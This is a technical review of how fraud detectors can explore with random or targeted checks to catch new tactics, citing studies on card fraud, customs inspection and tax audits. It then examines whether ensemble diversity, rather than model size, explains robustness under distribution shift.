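If every detector misses a new tactic and analysts check only flagged cases, the detectors may never get the labels they need to adapt. *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* (Soemers, Brys and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop in which the model scores new frauds as safe, investigators don't see them, and the model trained the following night is unlikely to score them any better.

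Exploration breaks the loop by sending analysts some cases for what they may teach, not for how suspicious they look. Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases a day, 50 of them a new kind of fraud, and analysts check 200 cases at random. The number of new frauds they find per day is, on average,

200 × 50/100,000 = 0.1

so the first find takes about ten days, and by then about 500 frauds have got through. The wait varies a good deal, with a 5% chance that analysts still have nothing after 30 days. An attacker who sends only 25 frauds a day doubles the average wait but still gets about 500 through, because each fraud has the same 1 in 500 chance of a check.

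One example is rarely enough to retrain a detector, and at this rate 20 examples would take 200 days. But analysts can use the first example to decide where to look next. In card fraud, for instance, investigators typically review all the recent transactions on a compromised card, so finding one fraudulent transaction can produce several labels.

### Labels that arrive late or not at all

The benefit of exploration depends on whether the labels would arrive without it. Cardholders report many frauds themselves, so exploration finds those frauds sooner. Nobody reports an undervalued shipment to customs, so that fraud may never be labelled unless the shipment is inspected.

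Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how late labels affect fraud detection, using more than 75 million online card transactions. Investigators could check 100 cards a day, and the labels for all other transactions arrived a week later. The researchers trained a model on about a week of fully labelled transactions. In the 2014–2015 data, 30% of the cards it picked were fraudulent when the labels were current, compared with 25% when they were a week old.

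They got better results by training one model on investigators' recent findings and another on the late labels, then averaging the two scores. The pair reached 37%, compared with 32% for the first model alone and 25% for the second. Training a single model on all the labels also gave only 25%, because the late labels far outnumbered the recent ones.

The model trained only on investigators' findings ranked a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest transaction 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the model with full, current labels. Investigators had checked only risky-looking cards, so the first model had learned little about other traffic, which matters for detecting new tactics. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a standard correction that gives more weight to the kinds of case investigators rarely check, but it made the choice of cards worse. No such correction can help with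 kinds of case that investigators never check.

Card systems usually treat a transaction as honest if nobody disputes it for long enough, so a fraud that both the detector and the cardholder miss is wrongly labelled honest in the training data. Automatic blocking leaves orders without a reliable label, since the operator never learns whether a blocked order was really fraudulent. Tax and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a control group of orders that the system always approves. This gives unbiased labels but lets some fraud through.

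### Ways of choosing what to check

Random checks treat every case alike. Other methods try to find informative cases faster:

- **Uncertainty:** check the cases where the model is least sure of the answer.
- **Dissimilarity:** spread the checks over cases that differ from each other, so that analysts don't label the same kind repeatedly.
- **Proportional risk:** draw cases at random, but make a case with twice the estimated risk twice as likely to come up.

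The results depend heavily on how the current model scores the new fraud. In the 100,000-case example, suppose 1,000 cases score about 0.5, the most uncertain value, and the average score over all cases is 0.01. The table gives the expected number of new frauds found per day with 200 checks.

| Rule | New frauds score 0.5 | New frauds score 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Most uncertain | 10 | 0 |
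| Proportional to score | 5 | 0.02 |
| Half random, half most uncertain | 5.05 | 0.05 |

Checking uncertain cases finds new frauds a hundred times faster than random checks if they confuse the model, but never finds them if the model is confident that they are safe. Proportional selection finds them eventually, but takes about 50 days on average. The mixed rule has half the yield of whichever method suits the fraud, but it always has some chance of finding it. This is the basic case for varied exploration, and it's strongest when the operator has no idea what the next tactic will look like.

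*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research that found the same pattern in changing data. Checking uncertain cases helped with changes near the boundary between the classes, while checking random cases worked better for changes far from it.

Spreading checks over dissimilar cases favours fraud that looks unusual, so it offers little against an attacker who copies ordinary customers closely. It can also waste checks on honest orders because, as Tax and colleagues warn, a change to a shopping site can make many of them look like outliers at once. Predict-Detect uses another targeted method, checking cases on which a hidden detector disagrees with the visible one, but this misses any fraud that fools both.

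### Customs inspection in three countries

The clearest evidence for exploring comes from customs inspections. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, used several years of import records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Officers there had inspected nearly all goods, so the records included correct labels even for goods that a more selective system would have skipped.

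The simulated system started with one month of labelled records and retrained every week on the goods it had selected for inspection. The inspection rate fell from 100% to 10% over the first weeks and then stayed at 10%. One version always inspected the goods that a neural network scored as most suspicious. The others selected 90% of their inspections that way and used the other 10% for exploration. The table shows the extra tax collected as a share of the maximum that inspecting 10% of the goods could have raised.

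| Choice of goods | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious only | 59.6% | 83.2% | 15.6% |
| 10% random | 61.5% | 84.0% | 56.7% |
| 10% by the best targeted method | 61.8% | 84.6% | 57.7% |

Exploration made a very large difference in country T, where trade patterns changed a lot, and very little in the other two countries. On artificial data covering a single year, exploring with random checks lowered revenue slightly, from 30.3% to 29.1%.

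In country T, the system without exploration made about 411,000 inspections but covered only 1,392 importers, because it kept returning to those it already rated as suspicious. With 10% exploration, it made the same number of inspections, reached thousands more importers and found more than twice as many frauds. Almost all of this gain came from what the model learned from the exploratory checks, which found little themselves. Most of these checks were on goods that the system without exploration would have ignored. Those goods raised an average of $180 each, compared with $1,882 for goods that only the better-informed model selected.

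One importer had declared 59 shipments in two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, without an inspection. An exploratory check then caught a small fraud, and the retrained model later caught larger ones, although the importer mixed them with honest shipments. Kim and colleagues report that the exploring system inspected goods from 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of sporadic fraud, and that the system without exploration inspected goods from only 74 of them.

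### How much to explore

The best amount of exploration varies between countries. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth country, C, and compared fixed shares of random checks from 0% to 100%. Here a model built from decision trees picked out the suspicious goods. The best share of random checks was 20% in country C, 10% in country T and 0% in the other two.

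An operator can't know the best share in advance, so the researchers built a method called ADAPT to adjust it. ADAPT first measures how far the incoming goods differ from those of the last four weeks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and limits the choice to shares within 0.25 of that score. It then chooses among these shares with a bandit rule, which tries several options and increasingly favours those that have worked well. The table shows revenue over the last six months, again relative to the maximum.

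| Country | Most suspicious only | Best fixed share, chosen in hindsight | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 28.8% | 37.7% | 36.6% |
| T | 10.9% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
| M | 96.6% | 96.6% | 88.6% |
| N | 77.6% | 77.6% | 75.0% |

ADAPT works like insurance. It prevented the collapse in country T but cost 8 percentage points in country M, where no exploration was needed.

Most of the benefit came from measuring change in the goods. Without the bandit rule, that measure gave similar results in three countries but did much worse in country M, at 74.4%. The bandit rule without the measure reached only 24.4% in country C, less than a system that never explored. The rule had 21 shares to try, many of them far too high, and one week's result doesn't capture how that week's random checks will help the model in later weeks.

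Exploration also lowers performance at first. In country C, the system that never explored did best until about mid-2018, more than two years into the data, so an operator who judged exploration by its first year would have dropped it.

Card investigators may be even less patient. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that investigators would ignore requests to check transactions that are probably honest, since each such check means skipping a riskier one. In the data that Carcillo and colleagues used, about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, so 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every five days. They conclude that no real system could choose all its checks at random. A system could still choose a small share of them that way.

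### Letting results choose the method

A bandit rule can also choose between methods of selecting cases. Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, proposed such a rule, called CAFDA. It mixes five methods: two that pick the most suspicious case (one retrains the model after each check and the other doesn't), random choice, and two that pick the case expected to improve the model most. It works as follows:

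1. Each method starts with an equal chance of use.
2. CAFDA draws a method at random according to these chances, and that method picks a case for the analyst.
3. If the case is fraudulent, CAFDA multiplies that method's chance by 1.2. If not, it multiplies it by 0.8.
4. It keeps every chance between 0.001 and 0.95, then rescales them so that they add up to 1.

Marfaing and Garcia tested CAFDA on three standard datasets, including one of card transactions. It found frauds about as fast as picking the most suspicious case. Methods that explored for the first 100 checks and then switched to suspicious cases never caught up. But tactics did not change in these datasets, so the tests left out the main reason to explore.

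The rule could work badly against a new tactic that appears alongside an old one. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, a method's chance tends to shrink unless at least 55% of its checks find fraud. Suppose picking suspicious cases succeeds 70% of the time because the old fraud continues. The other methods then fall to about one check in a thousand each. With 200 checks a day, random choice would get one check every five days and take about 10,000 days on average to find the new fraud. CAFDA reacts much better if the old fraud stops, since about 30 consecutive failures reduce the dominant method's chance to the level of the others. A fixed minimum budget for exploration would avoid the first problem, as would giving extra credit for frauds that the other methods would have missed.

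Soemers and colleagues used a bandit rule to choose individual card transactions to investigate, with exploration coming from disagreement within an ensemble. Their system groups transactions with similar expected losses and keeps a set of models, for example 100. Each new label is used to train each model with probability ½, so the models gradually diverge. For every investigation, the system picks one model at random and checks a transaction that this model rates highly. The choice of model has little effect on which transactions get checked unless the models disagree.

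They first tested this on 48 hours of real transactions, with one investigation every 800 seconds. Of the transactions the bandit system chose to check, 66.9% were fraudulent, compared with 45.5% for the better of two conventional models. A version that also learned from unlabelled transactions reached 72.4%. They then used a simulator that banned each card caught in fraud and replaced the fraudster with a new one, so fraudsters who escaped detection stayed longer. Over 125 simulated streams, 39.1% of the bandit system's checks found fraud, compared with 8.3% for the better conventional model.

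These gains can't be credited to exploration alone, because the bandit system also learned from every investigation, while the conventional models never updated during the test. A system that updated just as often but always checked the most suspicious transaction might have done as well, but Soemers and colleagues didn't test one.

### Whether the checks reveal the true pattern

Updating after every check isn't always enough, as Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, showed with simulated insurance claims. Each claim has two features, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and the chance of fraud is

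1/(1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂))

where the true weights θ₁ and θ₂ are both 1. The insurer starts with a wrong guess about the weights and updates it after each of 1,000 investigations.

An insurer who always investigated the claim most likely to be fraudulent chose the same kind of claim every time, with both features equal to 1. No matter how many of these claims the insurer investigates, the results reveal only the sum of the weights. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would fit the results equally well, yet they give a claim with features (0, 1) a 62% chance of being fraudulent instead of the true 73%. When the insurer drew claims at random in proportion to their estimated risk, the estimates settled on the true weights.

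Revelas and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that a selection rule learns the true pattern if the investigated claims keep varying enough to separate the effects of all the features. In a second simulation, proportional selection learned low fraud probabilities better than Thompson sampling, a bandit method that rarely returns to groups it has estimated to be safe. But proportional selection had the correct formula and needed to learn only one weight, while Thompson sampling had to learn 50 groups separately. The fraud pattern also stayed fixed in both simulations, so they did not directly test how quickly either rule would detect a new tactic.

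Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the US tax authority, which audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year alongside its targeted audits. In their simulations on past random audits, choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised plenty of revenue but gave badly biased estimates of how much tax people underpaid overall. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias.

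They also designed a method that draws returns at random from groups, with riskier groups more likely to be chosen. Because every return has a known chance of selection, the tax authority can correct for the uneven sampling. For example, a return with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 returns. This method collected about as much revenue as the others and gave unbiased estimates, although the estimates varied more.

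A fraud team could use the same calculation to estimate how much its detectors miss. In the earlier example, 30 days of random checks would cover 6,000 cases and find three of the new frauds on average. Three examples are few for retraining, but they suggest that about 50 of these frauds are getting through each day.

### Exploring at all and exploring in several ways

The customs results strongly support some exploration where patterns change, but not the use of several methods. In country T, random checks raised revenue by 41 percentage points, and the best targeted method added only one more point. The targeted methods combined uncertainty with dissimilarity, so they already included some variety. When they chose all the goods to inspect, they were much better than random checks at finding fraud (up to 49.5% of possible revenue in country T, against 11.1%). The advantage nearly disappeared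 when 90% of inspections already went to suspicious goods.

Random checks may have done so well because fraud was common. About 8% of goods in country T were fraudulent, and the exploratory inspections there found roughly nine frauds a week. In the 100,000-case example, the new fraud makes up only 0.05% of cases, so random checks find one every ten days. A targeted method that suits the fraud could save much more time there, but the customs data can't show how often a targeted method would suit a new fraud.

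Of these studies, only the one on CAFDA mixed several distinct ways of choosing cases, and its data did not change. A fair test would remove one type of fraud from the training data, introduce it later, and compare dividing the budget among the methods with using the whole budget on each method alone. Until someone runs this test, the argument for variety rests mainly on the methods having different blind spots.

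### Attackers who learn the checking rule

An attacker can learn to avoid exploratory checks that follow a targeted rule. The targeted customs method of Kim and colleagues favours goods that would change the model most, and gives extra weight to those with uncertain predictions. Other things being equal, a shipment that the model scores at 0.5 gets about 400 times the weight of one scored at 0.01. An importer who learns which shipments the model scores low can therefore escape both the exploratory checks and the checks on suspicious goods. ADAPT's measure of change has a similar weakness, because fraud that closely resembles ordinary trade won't increase it.

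Kim and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They designed a version that falls back on random checks when the model performs poorly on recent labelled goods, which they treat as a possible sign of an attack. They couldn't test this defence with their data, because the importers in the records were not responding to the simulated system. In ordinary use, the fallback made little difference when 90% of inspections went to suspicious goods.

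The simulated fraudsters in Soemers and colleagues' study responded to the bandit system only by being replaced when caught. Fraud turned up in 54.8% of the system's checks in streams created against random selection, compared with 35.1% in streams created against the bandit system itself. These fraudsters did not probe the system or work out how it chose cases, so a more capable attacker might lower the figure further.

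An attacker can learn nothing about random checks except how often they happen. At 200 checks in 100,000 cases, each fraud has a 0.2% chance of discovery, which would deter an attacker only if the loss from getting caught were about 500 times the gain from one fraud. Random checks are therefore useful mainly because one discovered fraud can expose many related ones, as it did with the customs importer. An attacker can make such links harder to find by using a new identity and a slightly different method each time.

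## Whether gains under natural distribution shift come from diversity

Researchers have often reported that ensembles lose less accuracy than single models when the data shift without an attacker. But an ensemble has more parameters and uses more computation than any of its members, so its size alone could explain the gain, without any contribution from the members' differences. Most of the experiments below test fixed models, whereas the ensembles in the earlier experiments on streams kept learning from new labels.

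### Members that agree in training and differ later

Suppose every spam message in a filter's training data contains the word "prize" and comes from a newly registered domain, and no legitimate message has either feature. A rule that blocks the word and a rule that blocks new domains would both classify these data perfectly. If many honest businesses then register new domains, the domain rule starts to raise false alarms but the word rule doesn't. Researchers call this underspecification because the training data don't determine how a model will behave on different data.

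Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to new, unlabelled data while it is in use, usually by making its predictions more confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted the same image classifier to blurred photographs five times, changing only the random seed. All five runs ended with almost the same average uncertainty (an entropy between 0.241 and 0.249), but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and an operator without labels could not have told the best run from the worst.

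An ensemble could hedge by including several of the possible rules. Training the members separately doesn't guarantee this, since they may all learn whichever rule is easiest. Some methods therefore encourage members to differ, for instance by training them to agree on familiar data and disagree on unfamiliar data. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, starts from a single trained network, makes random changes to one layer, and refits the next layer so that the output on familiar data stays nearly the same. Repeating this gives a set of networks that agree on familiar inputs but can differ elsewhere. Quint warns that a shift need not increase disagreement, because the refitted layer may also cancel the random changes on shifted inputs.

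### Corrupted photographs

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) compared a deep ensemble with more efficient alternatives on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on copies of those photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity.

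Hydra Ensembles makes three copies of one trained network and removes some attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of the image) from each. It then trains the copies a little further and merges them into a model that takes about 7% longer to run than the original. Packed Ensembles, an older method, splits one network's capacity among several smaller members.

| Model | Unaltered images | Mildest corruption | Harshest corruption |
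|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.7% | 70.4% | 32.0% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 82.2% | 73.1% | 36.0% |
| Hydra, three pruned copies | 81.2% | 71.7% | 36.8% |
| One pruned copy | 80.7% | 70.6% | 34.9% |
| Packed Ensembles | 79.2% | 68.1% | 28.8% |

The deep ensemble's lead over a single network grew from 1.5 percentage points on unaltered images to 4 points under the harshest corruption. That lead is still small compared with the more than 44 points that every model in the table lost.

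The single pruned copy is the most informative comparison. It was no more accurate than the original network on unaltered images, but about 3 points more accurate under the harshest corruption. Hydra beat the original by 4.8 points, so a single copy achieved roughly three fifths of that gain. The copy's improvement may come from the extra training after pruning, which used randomly altered images. Packed Ensembles did worse than a single network at every severity, probably because its members were too small.

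### Groups that are rare in training

A shift can also change how common different groups are. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier may learn to recognise grass and then fail on cows in a desert. Researchers measure this problem by worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) keeps a trained network but replaces its last layer with an ensemble of 15 simple classifiers. Each classifier has one learned point, or prototype, per class and favours the class whose prototype is nearest to the input's features. The classifiers differ because each trains on its own random, class-balanced sample of held-out data, and because a penalty discourages prototypes of the same class from pointing in similar directions.

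The table shows worst-group accuracy on five of their nine datasets, without any labels for the groups.

| Task | Original network | With the diverse ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds on varied backgrounds | 77.9% | 94.1% |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 66.5% | 84.6% |
| Animals, including kinds unseen in training | 53.3% | 63.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Toxic online comments | 69.4% | 68.9% |

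Diversity seems to account for only part of these gains. In a test on four datasets, using 15 prototypes per class instead of one raised worst-group accuracy by a relative 3.7% on average, while the whole method improved on the original network by about 16%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the type of classifier and retraining it on balanced data, which could also be done with a single classifier.

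To and colleagues also varied diversity while keeping the number of classifiers the same. When all the classifiers trained on the same sample, adding more soon stopped helping. Training each classifier on its own random sample worked better, and adding the penalty to that worked best. This is good evidence that diversity itself helped, although To and colleagues have no theory of why it improves worst-group accuracy.

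### Adapting several copies without labels

Shamsi and colleagues separate the benefit of having several models from the benefit of making them differ. They adapted several copies of a network to corrupted images, updating only the layers that rescale the network's internal signals, and averaged the copies' predictions. Other versions rewarded differences in the copies' predictions, parameters or gradients. The table shows average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. In one test the network adapted to a single image at a time, and in the other the mix of classes kept changing.

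| Version | Vision transformer, one image at a time | ResNet-50, changing mix of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.91% | 30.60% |
| One adapted copy | 60.57% | 41.65% |
| Several adapted copies | 62.17% | 41.74% |
| Several copies pushed apart | 62.94% to 63.36% | 42.26% to 43.27% |

In the first test, adapting one copy added about 31 points, using several copies added 1.6, and making the copies differ more added another 0.8 to 1.2. The gains from using several copies were largest where a single copy was unreliable. Two of the 15 corruptions, zoom blur and reduced contrast, accounted for about 60% of the 1.6 points.

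In the second test, using several copies made almost no difference. The best method for making them differ added 1.5 points, and about two thirds of that came from fog, where accuracy rose from 1.4% to 15.8%. The unadapted network had scored 33.6% on fog, so diversity only partly reversed the loss caused by adaptation.

### Choosing the weights for a shift

The same members can give very different results depending on how the system weights them. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combined eight existing language models and chose weights that limit how fast the loss grows as the mix of classes moves away from the familiar one. If R(w, q) is the expected loss with weights w and class mix q, and q₀ is the familiar mix, they look for the weights with the smallest κ such that

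R(w, q) ≤ τ + κ·D(q, q₀) for every mix q

Here τ is the loss the operator will accept on familiar data, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For example, if two classes are equally common in the familiar data and the new data contain only one of them, D is about 0.69. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 0.2, the loss is at most 0.64.

The most severe test used only cases from the class that the models found hardest. On a question-sorting task, equal weights gave 61.7% accuracy, the best rival method gave 69.9% and the new weights gave 72.0%. On film reviews, the figures were 25.1%, 32.5% and 36.3%. Every method used the same eight models, so the gains came from weights that made better use of the models' diversity than equal voting did. A larger τ improved accuracy under severe shift but lowered it when there was no shift.

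The gains were smaller under natural shifts. On news headlines from later years, the ensemble's accuracy in the worst year was 77.2%, against 77.0% for the best rivals. Running all eight models gave modest gains over the best single model, of 0.4 to 0.6 points on three of the four datasets and 2.8 points on question sorting.

### One larger model instead

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) raised the main objection to crediting diversity for these gains. They agreed that ensembles do better than their own members under shift, but argued that a larger single network can do equally well.

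They began with uncertainty. For a model that gives probability pᵢ to class i, let the uncertainty U be 1 − Σpᵢ². The ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

U of the ensemble = average U of the members + variance between the members

If one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 each, the members' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance between their predictions adds 0.08, so the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.42.

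Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, as supporters of ensembles had said, but each member was also less certain on those images. Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, and found almost the same disagreement on both. Measuring disagreement therefore helped little in detecting a shift once the members' own uncertainty was known.

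They also found that an ensemble's accuracy on shifted images was about what its accuracy on familiar images would predict for a single network. Suppose single networks with 80% accuracy on familiar images typically reach 60% on shifted ones, and those with 82% typically reach 63%. An ensemble of the 80% networks that scores 82% and 63% is more accurate than its members, but no more robust than a single network that scores 82% on familiar images. It would need to score above 63% on shifted images to show a separate benefit from ensembling. In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks and one wider network had nearly the same average error, and they tended to improve on the same images.

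Forcing members to differ can also make them less accurate. When two detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so two detectors that disagree on 10% of cases have an average error rate of at least 5%. If each was wrong on only 2% of cases before, that much disagreement would raise their average error rate from 2% to at least 5%. Training members to disagree only on unfamiliar data avoids these extra errors on familiar cases, but may still replace right answers with wrong ones after a shift.

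Later work on language models has weakened the claim that one larger model is always as good. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that, at the same total number of parameters, adding members to an ensemble reached a lower limit on the loss than enlarging one model. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) also estimated a much lower limit for combinations of up to 71 models than for single ones (1.25 against 2.21). But it scored each combination by its best member's loss on each input, and in real use the best member for each input isn't known.

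Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, help to explain why model size matters. They split the avoidable part of the members' average loss into a part that averaging removes, which appears as disagreement between members, and a part that remains in the ensemble. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the remaining part shrinks faster. For one family of models, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the removable part by about 31% and the remaining part by about 42%. Combining models therefore captures a growing share of the possible improvement, and they conclude that ensembles become more competitive with a single model as large as all the members together. They also found that members differ less the longer they train together before separating, which counts against low-compute ensembles made from a single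 trained network.

None of these three studies settles the question about shift, because they compare how well models predict text, not how much accuracy they keep when the data changes. A fair test would compare three systems that use equal computation and are equally accurate on familiar data: a single large model, an ordinary ensemble, and an ensemble whose members are made to differ. Otherwise, an ensemble may win because it is bigger or was already more accurate. Shamsi and colleagues and To and colleagues compare ensembles with and without added diversity, but their main comparisons don't include a larger single model. Abe and colleagues do include larger models, but they mostly studied ordinary ensembles, so their results are less informative about methods that push members towards different rules.

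### Accuracy, confidence and noticing a shift

An ensemble can be more accurate than a single model and still report very unreliable confidence. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 57.5% under the harshest corruption. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. The ensemble still had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods tested, so ranking first doesn't show that an ensemble's confidence can be trusted after a severe shift.

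An ensemble can be overconfident because its members are too similar. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict the results of simulated car crashes. Nine of them had errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, about half that of a rival method, yet the ensemble's predicted error ranges were far too narrow. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) gives the same reason as for panels of judges, which is that disagreement between members can't reveal an error they share. Some of the calibration advantage of ensembles may also be available with less computation. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that the advantage of deep ensembles narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

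Detecting unfamiliar inputs is another distinct ability, so *ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) tests it separately from calibration. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compared a five-member deep ensemble with a single model designed to estimate its own uncertainty. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost equal, at 92.55% and 92.46%, but the single model scored 91.58 at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, while the ensemble scored 84.77.

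Gabetni and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-100. The deep ensemble scored a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one 86.1% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a single pruned network. That network had an advantage because the pruning used examples of unfamiliar images to decide which parts to keep, but another single network, pruned without such examples, still reached 88.8%. An operator who mainly wants a warning of shift may therefore do better with a single model built for that purpose than with an ordinary ensemble.

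### When an opponent chooses the shift

Average accuracy over many corruptions can hide a weakness that an opponent would use. In Shamsi and colleagues' second test, one adapted copy averaged 41.65% accuracy but scored only 1.0% on fog, so an opponent limited to those 15 corruptions would send only foggy images. Diversity can help more against such an opponent than the averages indicate. In the first test, the lowest accuracy on any corruption was 38.4% with one copy, 47.2% with several and 54.8% with the copies rewarded for different predictions, a much larger gain than the 2.8 points on average.

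Good results on a fixed list of corruptions, such as blur and fog, give little evidence about how well an ensemble resists real attackers. These corruptions don't change in response to the model, but attackers can design inputs against the whole ensemble, as in the worst-case tests described earlier.

The method of Cetinkaya and colleagues comes closer to handling an adversary, because its limit on the loss holds for every possible mix of classes, including the worst. But the limit assumes that the cases within each class stay the same. It still applies if a fraudster sends more of the usual frauds, since that changes only the mix, but not if a new tactic changes what the frauds look like.
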